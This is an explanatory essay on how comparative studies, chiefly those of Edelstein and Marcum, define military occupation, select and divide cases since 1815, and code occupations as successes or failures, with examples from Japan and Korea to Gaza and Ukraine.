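# How studies of foreign military occupation define and measure success

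## What a military occupation is and why its success is hard to measure

In a military occupation, an outside power's forces control and govern foreign territory without claiming to own it. The armies of Britain, Austria, Prussia and Russia occupied northern France from 1815 to 1818, after Napoleon's final defeat. The United States governed Japan from 1945 to 1952, and in 2003 the United States and Britain took over the government of Iraq. Such occupiers expect to hand the country back, but they have goals they want to achieve first. The powers that occupied France wanted a stable French monarchy that would not threaten its neighbours.

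It took the Iraq war to get political scientists counting how often occupiers get what they want. Edelstein (2004), in *Occupational Hazards*, found almost no academic literature on the question and drew up a list of 24 occupations since the Napoleonic Wars. He judged seven of them successes, which is 29 percent, along with four mixed results and thirteen failures. Eleven years later Marcum (2015), in *To Dictate the Peace*, a doctoral dissertation at the University of Maryland, assembled a much longer list of 137 occupations, three of them still going on. Of the 134 that had ended he counted 54 as successes, or 40 percent. (Marcum prints 41.6 percent, but his own counts give 40.3.)

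The two scholars agree that occupiers fail more often than they succeed, but one puts the success rate at three in ten and the other at four in ten. That difference matters to a government deciding whether to send an army. To interpret either figure, we need to know what its author counted as an occupation and as a success.

### How holding land came apart from owning it

For most of history, a ruler who took a province by force took it as his own. Marcum points out that modern historians who write of the Roman "occupation" of Britain or Spain apply a later idea to people who thought victory in war gave the victor property rights. Medieval doctrine was similar. The prince owned his land, and its inhabitants owed him allegiance because he protected them. An invader who drove him out broke that bond and could then demand the oath of allegiance for himself.

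Marcum credits Vattel, Rousseau and Locke with the idea that a state could control foreign soil for a time without claiming to own it, and places all three in the eighteenth century, though Locke died in 1704. The most useful version comes from Emer de Vattel, a Swiss jurist, who held in *The Law of Nations* (1758) that a conqueror's title to a town or province stays incomplete until the loser renounces it in a peace treaty or is defeated so thoroughly that it loses its sovereignty. Anyone who buys the town from the conqueror before then does so at their own risk. Vattel also wanted invading armies to leave civilians' private property alone. He had no separate legal name for the period between capture and treaty, but his rule implies such a period, during which somebody has to govern the place.

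*The Origins of the Concept of Belligerent Occupation* (Benvenisti, 2008) traces the modern law of occupation to two duties with unrelated origins. An occupying army must protect the lives and property of the inhabitants, and it must respect the sovereign rights of the government it has ousted. Benvenisti connects the second duty with the French Revolution, whose thinkers recast sovereignty as a collective claim to exclusive control over a territory and its nationals, and with the balance of power that sustained this idea in Europe. The idea mattered because an invader who expels a prince has a fair claim to the country if it belonged to the prince, but not if it belongs to the nation.

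The French armies themselves did not behave like occupiers in this sense. They overturned the governments of the lands they entered, and Napoleon annexed much of the territory he took. The practice became established only after 1815, when the powers that had met at the Congress of Vienna preferred borders and regimes to change through treaties they had helped negotiate. By 1844 the German jurist August Wilhelm Heffter was describing belligerent occupation as a legal condition separate from conquest.

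This history gives comparative scholars a good reason to begin in 1815. A list that reached back to 1700 would be filled with conquests by rulers who had no settled idea of holding land on any other terms. But the choice of date probably owes more to the Correlates of War project, the standard catalogue of modern wars, which begins with the end of the Napoleonic Wars. Edelstein and Marcum both worked through its list war by war. The concept of occupation itself took shape over a longer period. Arai-Takahashi (2012), in *Preoccupied with occupation*, begins the history of the legal doctrine in the late eighteenth century, and the great powers did not agree on a full written text until the end of the nineteenth.

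### The test in the Hague Regulations

The Hague peace conference of 1899 adopted the Hague Regulations, and a second conference revised them in 1907. Under Article 42 of the 1907 version, territory counts as occupied when it is "actually placed under the authority of the hostile army", and the occupation extends only as far as the army has established that authority and can exercise it. This is a test of fact, and it applies whether or not the war is just. An army that runs a captured city occupies it, whatever its government calls the arrangement. A general cannot occupy a province by proclamation if his troops have not reached it.

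The usual legal test for occupation is "effective control". Alongside his own definition, Edelstein gives a well-known one from Benvenisti's earlier work, in which an occupier has effective control of a territory to which it holds no sovereign title, without the sovereign's consent. The word "effective" has caused confusion because it suggests good performance. Marcum explains that lawyers mean only that the occupier is actively governing, well or badly, and he prefers the term "active control". As evidence, he looks for ordinary government work, such as settling local disputes, collecting taxes and managing the movement of goods and people. He also requires ground troops, since enforcing a no-fly zone weakens a government but does not replace it. Scholars still differ on how to distinguish occupation from annexation, colonial rule and short interventions.

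Once an army is in control, Article 43 of the same Regulations obliges it to restore public order and safety as far as possible, while respecting the laws in force "unless absolutely prevented". Afsah, in *Limits and Limitations of Power* (2006), finds three elements in this provision: the occupier's position rests on factual control, it has both a right and a duty to provide security, and the occupation is temporary because the occupied state continues to exist.

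The law of occupation does not provide a measure of success. An occupier could keep perfect order and respect every local law, yet achieve none of its aims. The United States pressed a new constitution on Japan, which is hard to reconcile with the duty to respect existing law, yet that occupation is the one people most often cite as a success. Afsah would not conclude from this that the rules are out of date. He reads them as protecting a population's right to settle its own political order, and he takes the failure of American plans in Iraq as a sign that foreign armies have little power to remake a society by decree. This is a serious argument about what occupiers should attempt, but it does not give scholars a legal definition of success.

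### What a comparative study does

A scholar first draws up a case list, which contains all the occupations the study covers and the rules for including or excluding them. The scholar then codes each case, which means assigning it to a category by a stated rule. Edelstein uses three categories (success, mixed and failure), while Marcum uses two and counts partial success as failure. The success rate is the share of completed cases that are coded as successes.

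Even this simple fraction depends on Edelstein's choices about which cases to count. He left out Bosnia, Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq because those occupations were still running in 2004. But he included Israel's occupation of the West Bank and Gaza, which was also still running, and coded it a failure. He also kept mixed cases in the denominator. Without them, his success rate would have been 7 in 20, or 35 percent. With 24 cases, changing the verdict on one moves the rate by about four points.

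Once they have a success rate, these researchers look for its causes, which is what interests most of them. Edelstein argues that an occupation can succeed when the population sees a need for it, when occupier and occupied fear the same outside enemy, and when the occupier's promise to leave is believable. In thirteen of his cases the population did not need help rebuilding, and eleven of those occupations failed. In seven it wanted help, and five succeeded. He did not test these figures for statistical significance because he considered the numbers too small.

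With 134 cases, Marcum could fit a regression, a statistical model that estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant. He used it to study how occupiers handle local politicians. Some occupiers give them almost no say, others try to win them over with concessions, and others adopt a strategy he calls "dictating", in which they leave the politicians some authority and then force them to accept or refuse the occupier's terms. In his model, occupiers who dictate have a 61 percent chance of success, compared with 28 percent for those who do not. This large difference rests on Marcum's own reading of the histories, from which he coded both the strategies and the outcomes. In any study of this kind, reclassifying enough cases as successes or failures may change the apparent causes of success.

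### Why the verdicts are hard to reach

Edelstein acknowledges that the success of occupations is difficult to code. Most occupiers achieve only some of their goals, so a one-word verdict loses a good deal of information. Occupiers also tend to stay until they have created enough stability to leave safely and claim some success. Judging them only by their achievements at departure would therefore make them look too successful, so Edelstein weighs achievements against costs. Money, troops and lives are fairly visible costs, but others are harder to count. For example, by holding the Philippines the United States gained a base in the Pacific but also a rival in Japan, and it is unclear how to count that rivalry. Goals also change during an occupation. Edelstein gives occupiers some credit for reaching a lesser goal after dropping an ambitious one, whereas Marcum holds them to their original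 goals.

Whether an occupation counts as a success can depend on when it is judged. American forces occupied Cuba from 1898 to 1902, withdrew, and returned in 1906. Edelstein requires an occupation to secure the occupier's interests well after it ends, and he codes the first Cuban occupation a failure because the Americans had to return. Marcum judges each occupation on the day it ends, and codes the same one a success. He worries about hindsight, since the officials who left in 1902 did not know about 1906, and the longer the interval, the more other causes affect the outcome. He observes that nobody would call the occupation of France in 1815 a failure because Prussian troops were occupying French territory again in 1871.

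Both rules are defensible. Marcum's is easier to apply consistently to 134 cases. Edelstein's seems closer to what occupiers want, since few governments would pay for an occupation to get a settlement that lasts only until the troops leave. But his rule requires him to decide how long a settlement must last, and he gives no number of years.

Edelstein and Marcum at least share a starting point, which is that success means getting what the occupier wanted. Other scholars use the word differently, and three meanings are in circulation:

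- On a goals measure, an occupation succeeds if the occupier secured what it wanted, in some studies weighed against the cost.
- On a resistance measure, it succeeds if the occupier faced little violent or nonviolent opposition.
- On an alignment measure, it succeeds if the country stayed friendly, peaceful or similar in regime to the occupier after control ended.

Japan after 1945 does well on all three, which may be why it dominates popular discussion. The United States wanted to prevent a revival of Japanese militarism, win Japan as an ally and rebuild its institutions. Edelstein finds that it did all of this, though it took almost seven years and an initial force of 450,000 troops. The population put up little opposition. The country was in ruins, the Japanese shared the American fear of the Soviet Union, and the Americans had kept the emperor as a symbolic leader. Japan then became a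 key American ally in the Cold War. Marcum, who looks at politicians where Edelstein looks mostly at the public, does find some resistance. Japanese leaders repeatedly tried to alter or undermine American demands over the constitution, the economy and rearmament, but they did so through bargaining, which fell far short of an insurgency.

The American occupation of South Korea, from 1945 to 1948, rates differently on each measure. It began in the same year as the occupation of Japan, and the United States had the same Soviet rival in mind. Edelstein records much popular resistance, so the occupation did badly on that measure. Koreans had just emerged from decades of Japanese colonial rule, the war had left their country relatively undamaged, and they wanted independence rather than another foreign administration. The occupation looks excellent on an alignment measure, because South Korea became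 a vital American ally. The Americans' goals were to prevent a Soviet takeover and leave behind a friendly government with a liberal economy. Edelstein weighs how far they achieved these goals against the difficulty they had in doing so, and codes the case as mixed. He adds that it took the Korean War, which broke out two years after the occupation ended, to cement the alliance, so it is doubtful how much of the later friendship the occupation produced.

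## Telling occupation from annexation, colonial rule and intervention

Edelstein and Marcum disagree about which foreign armies count as occupiers, a question that comes before how to define success. Both distinguish occupation from annexation, colonial rule and intervention. In an annexation, a state publicly claims the territory it has taken as permanently its own. Under colonial rule, it governs a foreign territory with no end in view and claims lasting rights there. In an intervention, it uses force inside another country without taking over the government. Both scholars can easily classify clear cases such as Japan after 1945, which the United States governed but did not claim to own. The hard cases are those in which an army governed foreign land for years while politicians at home were undecided, or not candid, about who would eventually keep it.

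### A plan to leave

Edelstein identifies an occupation by the occupier's intention. The occupier must intend from the outset to leave and return control to a local government, though it does not have to name a date. He sorted his cases by whether the incoming power meant to hand back sovereignty fairly soon, meant to stay longer, or had no particular plan for withdrawing.

Annexation clearly fails this test. Colonial rule is harder to classify, because colonies did become independent, and colonial governments often insisted that they were preparing them for independence. Edelstein answers that these governments were frequently willing to stay indefinitely while they did so. He distinguishes interventions from occupations by how long the troops stayed and how much control they took, rather than by intention. He therefore excludes the American operations in the Dominican Republic in 1965,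 Grenada in 1983, Panama in 1989 and Haiti in 1994.

He has a good theoretical reason for considering whether an occupier plans to leave. An occupier that does has limited time, because the occupied population wants it gone and its own public wants the troops home, but it still has to create enough stability to leave safely. A colonial power that expects to stay for generations is not under the same pressure, so we may learn little from its record about how occupiers fare.

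His study also counts the credibility of the promise to leave among the causes of success. He rates it low in twelve of his 24 cases, and none of those twelve succeeded. On his reading, then, in half his cases the occupier meant to leave but could not convince people that it would. Some of the doubters may have judged the occupier's intentions better than he has.

### What the army does

Marcum thinks intention is the wrong thing to build a definition on, and goes by conduct. He requires five things of an occupier:

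1. It uses its armed forces to defeat an opponent, or threatens to.
2. It captures territory from another government, anywhere from a single city to the whole country.
3. It displaces that country's central government there, though local and provincial officials may stay in their posts.
4. It does some of the governing itself.
5. It makes a political demand that the other side has to meet before the occupation will end.

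The first condition rules out armies that come by invitation. In 1918 the Ukrainian government, known as the Rada, asked Germany and Austria-Hungary for help against Soviet forces. By the middle of April the two armies had recovered the lost territory, and at the end of the month the Germans replaced the Rada with a government they preferred. Marcum leaves the case out because it began with consent. That exclusion seems questionable, since the consent ended when the Germans removed the government that had given it.

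The fifth condition excludes armies that hold a town purely for military advantage. Marcum also leaves out the Ottoman city of Adrianople, which Russia captured and ran in 1829, because Russia asked for nothing in exchange for giving it back.

To separate occupation from its neighbours, he treats sovereignty as a bundle of rights that can come apart, and picks out two of them. A state holds the right to govern when it makes the rules in a territory and can enforce them. It holds the right of ownership when it has formally claimed the territory as a permanent possession. The two rights combine in four ways:

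| | Does not claim ownership | Claims ownership |
|---|---|---|
| **Does not govern** | Intervention | Autonomous region |
| **Governs** | Occupation | Annexation or colonial rule |

Marcum's tentative example of an autonomous region is Taiwan, which China claims but does not govern. A claim to ownership has to be public, for example in a declaration or treaty, but it counts whether or not other states accept it. Under this scheme, an army can change category without moving. French troops took Rome in July 1849 and governed it until the pope returned in April 1850. They stayed for several more years, but in Marcum's terms they had stopped occupying Rome and were only intervening there.

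Finally, Marcum excludes cases in which the victor formally claims the territory within twelve months of the end of the fighting. He reasons that a state in a hurry to annex starts imposing its own laws and officials at once, as the Soviet Union did in Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, so there is no distinct period of occupation to study. He argues that states that wait longer often treat the territory differently in the meantime.

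### How lawyers define it

The legal test differs from both of these. Edelstein calls Benvenisti's definition, effective control without title or consent, similar to his own, but it leaves out the occupier's plans, which matter most here. Under Benvenisti's definition, a conqueror who intends to keep a province permanently still occupies it until he acquires title.

Other lawyers have divided occupation into more categories. In *What Is a Military Occupation?* (1984), Adam Roberts distinguished seventeen forms. Some of the cases he discusses only loosely resemble wartime conquest. The Allies entered the Rhineland in 1918 under an armistice, and France and Belgium sent troops into the Ruhr in 1923, in peacetime. Germany took Bohemia and Moravia in March 1939, before the war began. South Africa stayed in Namibia after it had lost its legal right to govern there. Courts have accepted that the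 word "occupation", and at least some of the international rules that go with it, apply to all four. Seventeen forms may suit a court deciding a single dispute, but a scholar calculating a success rate has to decide whether each case counts as an occupation.

The legal distinction between occupation and colonial rule has also changed. Nineteenth-century jurists applied the law of occupation to land wars between European sovereigns but not to colonial campaigns. Feodor de Martens, a leading advocate of the laws of land warfare, argued that this law did not bind Russia in Bulgaria because the war's whole purpose was to free the population from the Ottoman system. Marcum lists the Russian presence in Bulgaria in 1878–79 as an ordinary occupation. Any list that starts in 1815 will contain cases like this that people at the time would have classified differently.

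### The hard cases

The two scholars treat the most disputed territories very differently:

| Territory | Edelstein | Marcum |
|---|---|---|
| Philippines, from 1898 | One American occupation, 1898–1945: failure | American, 1898–1942: failure; Japanese, 1942–45: failure; American, 1945–46: success |
| Syria and Lebanon under France | Leaves them out | 1918–46: failure |
| California and New Mexico | Does not list them | 1846–48: two successes |
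| France under Germany | Leaves it out | 1940–42 and 1942–44: two failures |
| Eastern Europe under the Soviet Union | Leaves it out | Six countries, with end dates from 1945 to 1958: six successes |

Neither test classifies the Philippines well. Edelstein acknowledges that some would call American rule there colonial. He still includes it because American leaders argued fiercely over whether to annex the islands and became less keen to stay after Filipino insurgents took up arms. He cites Theodore Roosevelt, who called the islands America's heel of Achilles. But Roosevelt said this in 1907, and the test concerns intentions at the outset. In 1898 the American government was still arguing about whether to annex the islands, so it had not yet formed an intention to leave them.

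Marcum includes the Philippines, although his own rule should exclude it. Spain ceded the islands to the United States in the Treaty of Paris of December 1898, four months after the fighting between the two countries stopped. A treaty of cession is the kind of public claim his rule covers, and this one falls well within his twelve months. The rule should also exclude Puerto Rico, which Spain ceded in the same treaty, but Marcum includes it and codes it as a success.

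France governed Syria and Lebanon under a League of Nations mandate and had pledged to lead them to independence. Edelstein doubts the pledge and excludes both cases, quoting the historian David Fromkin, who thought the French regarded it as window-dressing and came to annex. Yet he includes Iraq and Palestine, which Britain also held under mandates, and cites the mandate as a reason to rate the British promise to leave as moderately credible. British and French intentions may have differed, but one sentence from one historian is weak evidence for treating the same legal arrangement as sincere in one case and a pretence in the other. Marcum's test avoids this problem. France governed the territories without claiming to own them, so under that test it was an occupier for almost 28 years.

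Other scholars classify many of these places under colonialism. The *Appendix* to a study of harm to civilians lists 186 colonial wars between 1815 and 2003, including fighting in six of the territories on Edelstein's list: the Philippines, Haiti, the Dominican Republic, Iraq, Palestine, and the West Bank and Gaza. It counts a war as colonial when a European state, a settler state such as the United States or Israel, or another great power fights a non-sovereign opponent outside Europe and at least a thousand people die. These criteria do not include how the state holds the territory. The *Appendix* therefore does not strictly contradict Edelstein, but it shows how easily one study can use the same nineteen years in Haiti as evidence about colonial rule and another can use them as evidence about occupation.

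Marcum's definition ignores the occupier's plans, so it counts California and New Mexico as occupations even though President James Polk intended to annex both once the war with Mexico was over. In the meantime, Polk's secretary of war, William Marcy, held that conquest alone did not make New Mexico a permanent part of the United States, and American officers governed the two territories under Mexican law for almost two years.

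They also depend on when he says the occupations began. He dates both from August 1846, when American forces took control, so the cession of 1848 came more than twelve months later. But the armies were still fighting elsewhere in Mexico, and he dates the occupation of central Mexico only from October 1847. If he dated the other two from then as well, they would have lasted only about four months before Mexico signed the territories away, and both would drop off the list.

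### Occupations in the middle of a war

Edelstein excludes wartime occupations, such as Germany's occupation of France, because he thinks they lie between occupation and annexation. He argues that Germany meant to keep control of France, and that its rule looks temporary to us only because Germany lost. He leaves out Japan's rule over much of Southeast Asia for similar reasons.

The argument is reasonable, but it concerns the occupier's intentions and has little to do with whether a war is going on. Edelstein includes the British and American occupation of Italy, which he dates from 1943, in the middle of the same war. He even lists protecting Italy until Germany's defeat as one of its goals. The occupation qualifies because he thinks the Allies meant to leave. In effect, he excludes conquerors who meant to keep what they took. In the French case, this depends on a claim about what Germany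 would have done if it had won the war, which is hard to check against actual events.

Marcum dates an occupation from when the two sides stop fighting over the territory, even if the war continues elsewhere. Germany's occupation of France can therefore begin in 1940, while Britain was still in the war. He excludes what he calls rolling occupations, in which an army governs towns just behind a moving front. For instance, he dates the Allied occupation of Germany from May 1945, although the Allies were already running the German city of Aachen in 1944. Including wartime cases greatly lowers his success rate, because most of those occupiers failed.

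### The Soviet Union in Eastern Europe

Edelstein gives two reasons for leaving out the Eastern European countries that the Soviet Union controlled after 1945. Moscow kept a good deal of control over them throughout the Cold War, and if they were occupations, he could not identify an end date before 1989. The second reason is odd in a test of initial intentions, because the difficulty of dating the Soviet departure from Poland does not show whether Stalin planned in 1945 to leave. Edelstein does include eastern Austria and North Korea, where Soviet forces also arrived in 1945 but the occupations had clear end dates.

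Marcum supplies the missing dates. He dates the end of the Soviet occupation to December 1945 in Czechoslovakia, 1947 in Bulgaria, 1954 in East Germany, 1956 in Poland, 1957 in Hungary and 1958 in Romania. His dates for Poland and Hungary match the agreements under which Soviet troops stayed with the host government's formal consent. This fits his rule that an occupation ends when the occupier gives back the right to govern, whether or not its soldiers leave. By the same rule, he treats the Soviet invasion of Hungary in 1956 as enforcement within a continuing occupation.

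It is less clear that these cases meet his fourth condition. Long before 1956, Poland had its own communist government, which did the ordinary work of ruling, such as collecting taxes and settling disputes. If Moscow was governing Poland through it, a troop agreement signed by that dependent government is weak evidence that Moscow had stopped, and if Moscow was not, the occupation had ended years earlier. Lawyers have the same difficulty. A report by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) describes fixing the end of an occupation as "a thorny task" and has a section on indirect effective control, the idea that a state can occupy a country through local authorities it directs.

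### Whether anyone can read intentions

Marcum makes two objections to defining occupation by intention. First, we cannot infer motives from results when governments act strategically. A state may leave a province it wanted to keep because resistance made staying too difficult, or it may be unable to leave when it wants to. Second, historians disagree about motives even where the records are good. He gives the example of the Rhineland after the First World War, where scholars still dispute what France wanted. He would rather identify occupations by the occupier's conduct and treat its ambitions as one more variable that might affect success.

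Sometimes, though, the evidence of intention is excellent and Edelstein's test works well, as in Cuba. In the Teller amendment of 1898, the United States disclaimed any intention of exercising sovereignty over the island except to pacify it, and undertook to leave its government to its people. President William McKinley also publicly ruled out forcible annexation. The United States had therefore clearly committed itself to leaving before it withdrew in 1902, although it left on hard terms, keeping a right to return under the Platt amendment.

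It works much less well where a government has made no such commitment, or has made one but repeatedly delayed leaving. Edelstein says Britain entered Egypt in 1882 intending to withdraw quickly, and it pledged many times to do so, but by his dates it stayed until 1954. He counts all 72 years as an occupation because Britain originally planned to leave. He also quotes the historian Niall Ferguson, who describes the British policy of repeatedly promising to leave and then postponing it as "willful hypocrisy". If Britain never meant to keep its promises, Egypt should not be on Edelstein's list.

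Egypt is also a difficult case for Marcum. He treats a protectorate as much like a colony, in that ownership passes to the stronger state. Britain declared a protectorate over Egypt in 1914, but he counts the occupation as lasting until 1936.

The Ryukyu Islands, which the United States held from 1945 to 1972, are an even stranger case. Edelstein's table lists keeping control of the islands as the first American goal, and he codes the case as a success partly because they stayed under American control for 27 years. An occupier with that goal seems unlikely to have intended at the outset to leave. Edelstein seems to have included the case because the United States eventually returned the islands to Japan. If so, he inferred the intention to leave from the outcome after all.

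Intention is still relevant, but it is a poor test of which cases count as occupations, because researchers must then give a confident yes or no about the plans of governments that were often divided or changed their minds. Recording intention separately for each case, with "unclear" as an option, would cause fewer problems.

### Conquerors who meant to stay

The conduct test has the opposite weakness, which Marcum acknowledges. He counts states as occupiers even if they fully intended to annex, provided they governed for at least a year before formally declaring that intention. Prussia wanted the duchy of Schleswig when it seized the territory from Denmark in 1864, but its arrangements with Austria, its partner in that war, delayed annexation until August 1866. Marcum counts those two years as an occupation and codes it a success.

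Several more of his successes ended when the occupier absorbed the territory. Poland took in Vilnius in 1922, Germany annexed Luxembourg in 1942, and Israel extended its law to the Golan Heights in December 1981. He dates the end of each occupation to that month or year. This fits his definition, under which an occupation ends when the occupier either hands back the right to govern or claims ownership. But success in Luxembourg then means something very different from success in Japan. A government that wants to know whether it can reshape a country and then leave learns nothing useful from cases where the occupier succeeded by keeping the territory.

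Occupation is also hard to tell from annexation when both sides already claimed the land. Two of the three occupations Marcum lists as ongoing are China's of Aksai Chin, which India claims, and Ethiopia's of the border town of Badme, which Eritrea claims. China and Ethiopia each said the land was their own. Under the two-by-two table, these cases are annexations or else ordinary border disputes. They do not affect Marcum's success rate, because he excludes unfinished cases from it, but they suggest that he applied the ownership test loosely.

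On balance, Marcum's approach is the better way to build a list of occupations, because other scholars can check whether an army collected taxes and whether its government issued a claim to the territory. He could improve it by separating the occupations that ended in annexation from those that ended in a handover, so that readers could see the success rate for each.

### What annexation changes in law

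Both scholars distinguish annexation from occupation. In modern law, annexation is something an occupier may attempt during an occupation. RULAC's *Military occupation*, part of an online project that classifies armed conflicts, still applies the Hague test of fact, so an occupier's view that the land is now its territory does not determine whether the land is occupied. Under Article 47 of the Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949, an occupier also cannot strip people of the Convention's protection by annexing the land they live on.

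When Mexico ceded California in 1848, the United States acquired good title by the standards of the day, so the occupation ended in law as well as in practice. Since the United Nations Charter of 1945, lawyers have generally held that a state cannot gain title by force. A single rule on whether annexation ends an occupation will therefore misdescribe some cases in a study that covers two centuries. Marcum closes the Golan case in December 1981 as a success, but within days the Security Council declared Israel's decision to apply its law there null and void. On the legal view, the occupation has not ended, and Marcum would have to move the case from his successes to his unfinished cases.

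The International Court of Justice applied the modern rule in July 2024, in an advisory opinion on Israel's presence in the West Bank, East Jerusalem and Gaza. Advisory opinions carry authority but do not bind states. The Court found that Israel's policies amounted to annexation of large parts of the territory, but it did not conclude that this ended the occupation. It held, by eleven votes to four, that Israel's continued presence was unlawful, and said that Israel kept an occupier's duties towards the population until it left. The Court also said that an occupation's legal status does not change simply because it lasts a long time. In October 2025, in a second opinion that dealt mainly with humanitarian aid, the Court again treated Israel as an occupying power, including in Gaza. By contrast, Marcum dates the end of the occupation to 1994 in the West Bank and 2005 in Gaza.

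The 2024 opinion is also relevant to the dispute over intention. The Court reasoned that annexation presupposes an intent to control the territory permanently, and it looked for that intent in Israel's conduct, such as building settlements and applying Israeli law there. Inferring intention from conduct is much what Marcum would want. But the Court's reasoning concerns whether an occupier is also annexing territory, and a state does not stop being an occupier because it intends to stay.

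Ukraine shows how much the case lists can differ from the law. Russia declared Crimea part of its own territory in March 2014, within weeks of seizing it. In September 2022, seven months into its full-scale invasion, it claimed four more Ukrainian regions, including areas its army did not hold. The United Nations General Assembly rejected the second set of claims that October by 143 votes to 5. In law, the parts of these regions that Russian forces control are occupied, and Russia owes the people there an occupier's duties. Edelstein's definition would exclude them because Russia says it will never give them back, and Marcum's would exclude them because Russia claimed them so quickly. A government can therefore keep a conquest off either list by declaring it permanent early enough.

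## Drawing up the list of occupations since 1815

No official register of occupations exists, so Edelstein and Marcum both started from the Correlates of War catalogue. Each then added or dropped cases by their own rules and decided how to divide and date the rest. These decisions, along with their different definitions of occupation, explain why one list has 24 entries and the other 137.

### From wars to occupations

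The Correlates of War project counts a conflict as an interstate war when the forces of recognised states fight each other and at least a thousand combatants die within a year. Marcum used the list of these wars in the project's 2010 handbook, *Resort to War*, and changed several entries after reading the histories. He examined 90 wars, from the Neapolitan War of 1815 to the invasion of Iraq in 2003. For each war, he identified the territories the two sides had planned to capture and checked whether an army then governed any of them. In the Anglo-Persian War of 1856–57, for example, Britain planned attacks on several places in and around the Persian Gulf to make Persia withdraw from the city of Herat, but only Bushire became an entry on his list of occupations.

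He found occupations in 37 of the wars and none in the other 53. One of the 53 is the Gulf War of 1990–91, although Iraq held Kuwait for almost seven months. Iraq declared Kuwait annexed within a week of invading, so he presumably excluded the case under his rule against counting quick annexations.

Marcum starts with an existing catalogue of wars because it covers the whole world and because using somebody else's list leaves a scholar less freedom to pick occupations that suit an argument. He accepts that he misses occupations that began with less fighting, such as the American ones in Cuba in 1906, Haiti in 1915 and the Dominican Republic in 1916.

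The method leads to some odder omissions. Marcum leaves out Russia's occupation of Moldavia and Wallachia, two Ottoman territories in what is now mostly Romania, because it began in July 1853 and the Crimean War did not begin until October. He also leaves out Austria's occupation of them in 1854, because the catalogue does not list Austria as a belligerent. But he includes Russia's earlier occupation of them, from 1828 to 1834, because it began during a war in the catalogue. The catalogue puts wars against peoples it does not classify as states on a separate list, and Marcum did not use that list. This is probably one reason he has 77 occupations in Europe and only four in Africa south of the Sahara.

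Edelstein also searched the historical record for occupations that did not follow a war. Four of his 24 cases seem to have come from this search: the three American ones that Marcum misses, and Russia's occupation of Ili, a region of western China, from 1871 to 1881. He codes Ili as mixed and the other three as failures. These may be the most relevant cases on either list for a government thinking of occupying a weak neighbour after little or no fighting.

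However, Edelstein does not say which histories he searched, so nobody can repeat the search to check for missing cases. He criticises earlier studies of nation building for not explaining how they chose their cases, but this part of his own method is open to the same criticism. The well-known French and Belgian occupation of the Ruhr in 1923 does not appear on either list as a separate case.

### Cases they leave out on purpose

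Both scholars exclude places governed by the United Nations, but for different reasons. Edelstein thinks that local people often welcome the UN, and that the countries involved feel less pressure to leave because they share the burden. Marcum excludes these places because the UN arrives by agreement and does not invade. He includes occupations that an international organisation joined later if states still held the power to govern. It can be hard to say who is governing. Edelstein lists Kosovo as an unfinished NATO occupation, although a UN mission ran its civil administration from 1999. Marcum examined the Kosovo war and found no occupation.

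Marcum excludes occupations by consent, which rules out both Ukraine in 1918 and the liberated countries that American and British forces helped to run late in the Second World War under civil affairs agreements with allied governments. This fits his interest in how victors impose terms on an opponent, but it probably removes some of the easiest occupations on record.

He also excludes armies that govern part of their own country after a civil war, as the Union army did in the American South. He argues that these may be cases of martial law, and that a state governing its own land has taken no rights from another state. A study of how soldiers manage a hostile population might reasonably include the South. His exclusion of control from the air is easier to defend. Governments use air power partly to keep their soldiers away from the local population, so occupier and occupied have little contact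 to study.

Edelstein excludes two types of occupation that Marcum includes. In what he calls a collateral occupation, the victor holds territory until the loser pays an indemnity. After the Franco-Prussian War, 50,000 German troops stayed in six French departments until France had paid 1.5 billion francs. In a caretaker occupation, the occupier holds a territory until its future is settled, as Britain did in the former Italian colonies of Cyrenaica, Tripolitania, Eritrea and Somalia. The only reason Edelstein gives for excluding these types is that they are "qualitatively different" from occupations meant to remove a threat or rebuild a country.

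Collecting a debt is much simpler than changing how a country is governed, and the creditor can easily tell when it has succeeded. Marcum codes three occupations that secured indemnities as successes: the German occupation of France, Spain's of Tétouan in Morocco (1860–62) and Japan's of Weihaiwei in China (1895–98). Of the four British caretaker cases, he codes two as successes and two as failures.

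But Edelstein does not apply the distinction consistently. He describes Russia's goal in Ili as stabilising the region until China could administer it, which sounds like caretaking. He also keeps the occupation of France that began in 1815, though the occupying powers had imposed an indemnity. It is the only success he finds outside the period around the end of the Second World War. He could reply that the occupiers mainly wanted to stop France from threatening Europe again. The exclusion would then depend on which of an occupier's goals was the main one, and historians could reasonably disagree about that.

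### What counts as one occupation

When an army takes several provinces in one war, a scholar has to decide whether to record one occupation or several. Marcum usually records several, dividing a war into its theatres of operation. He counts four American occupations in the Mexican-American War: California, New Mexico, northern Mexico and central Mexico. He codes northern Mexico as a failure and the other three as successes.

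The failure in northern Mexico shows how dividing a war into separate occupations can change the count of successes. By September 1846 President Polk had realised that holding the north would not force the Mexican government to accept his terms, and he ordered General Winfield Scott to land at Vera Cruz and march on Mexico City. Mexico accepted terms in February 1848, while American troops held both regions, and Marcum dates the end of both occupations to July 1848. If he had treated them as one campaign against one government, he would have counted a single success. Dividing them usefully shows that the first plan did not work, but it also adds a failure to the record of a war in which the United States got its treaty.

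The division also depends on intentions, which Marcum did not want in his definition. He says he concentrates on the territory a state intends to capture, which he identifies from war plans. Such plans are probably easier to document than a government's thoughts about who should eventually own a province, but two historians could still read the same plans and divide a campaign differently.

Gaza appears four times in his table:

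| Occupier of Gaza | Dates | Marcum's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Egypt | 1948–56 | Failure |
| Israel | 1956–57 | Failure |
| Egypt | 1957–67 | Failure |
| Israel | 1967–2005 | Failure |

There is a case for this, because control changed hands each time. Edelstein lists Gaza and the West Bank from 1967 as a single entry and omits the Egyptian periods. Marcum divides Israel's 1967 conquests into four entries, counting Gaza and the West Bank as failures and the Golan Heights and Sinai as successes.

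Scholars also have to decide how to list an occupation by several states. Marcum first excludes states that only sent help. Bavaria, Saxony and others contributed troops to the occupation of France in 1815, but only Austria, Britain, Prussia and Russia made the decisions. He then considers how closely the governing states coordinated their goals and strategies. If they mostly cooperated, he makes one entry under a primary occupier. If they competed, he makes a separate entry for each side.

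Iran in the Second World War shows why he might want separate entries. Britain and the Soviet Union both occupied the country from 1941, and he codes the British occupation as a success and the Soviet one as a failure, a difference that a single entry would have hidden. But the rule leaves a lot to judgment. Austria and Bulgaria share one entry for Serbia in the First World War, while Germany and Italy have separate entries for Greece in the Second, though in both cases the occupiers were allies who divided the country into zones.

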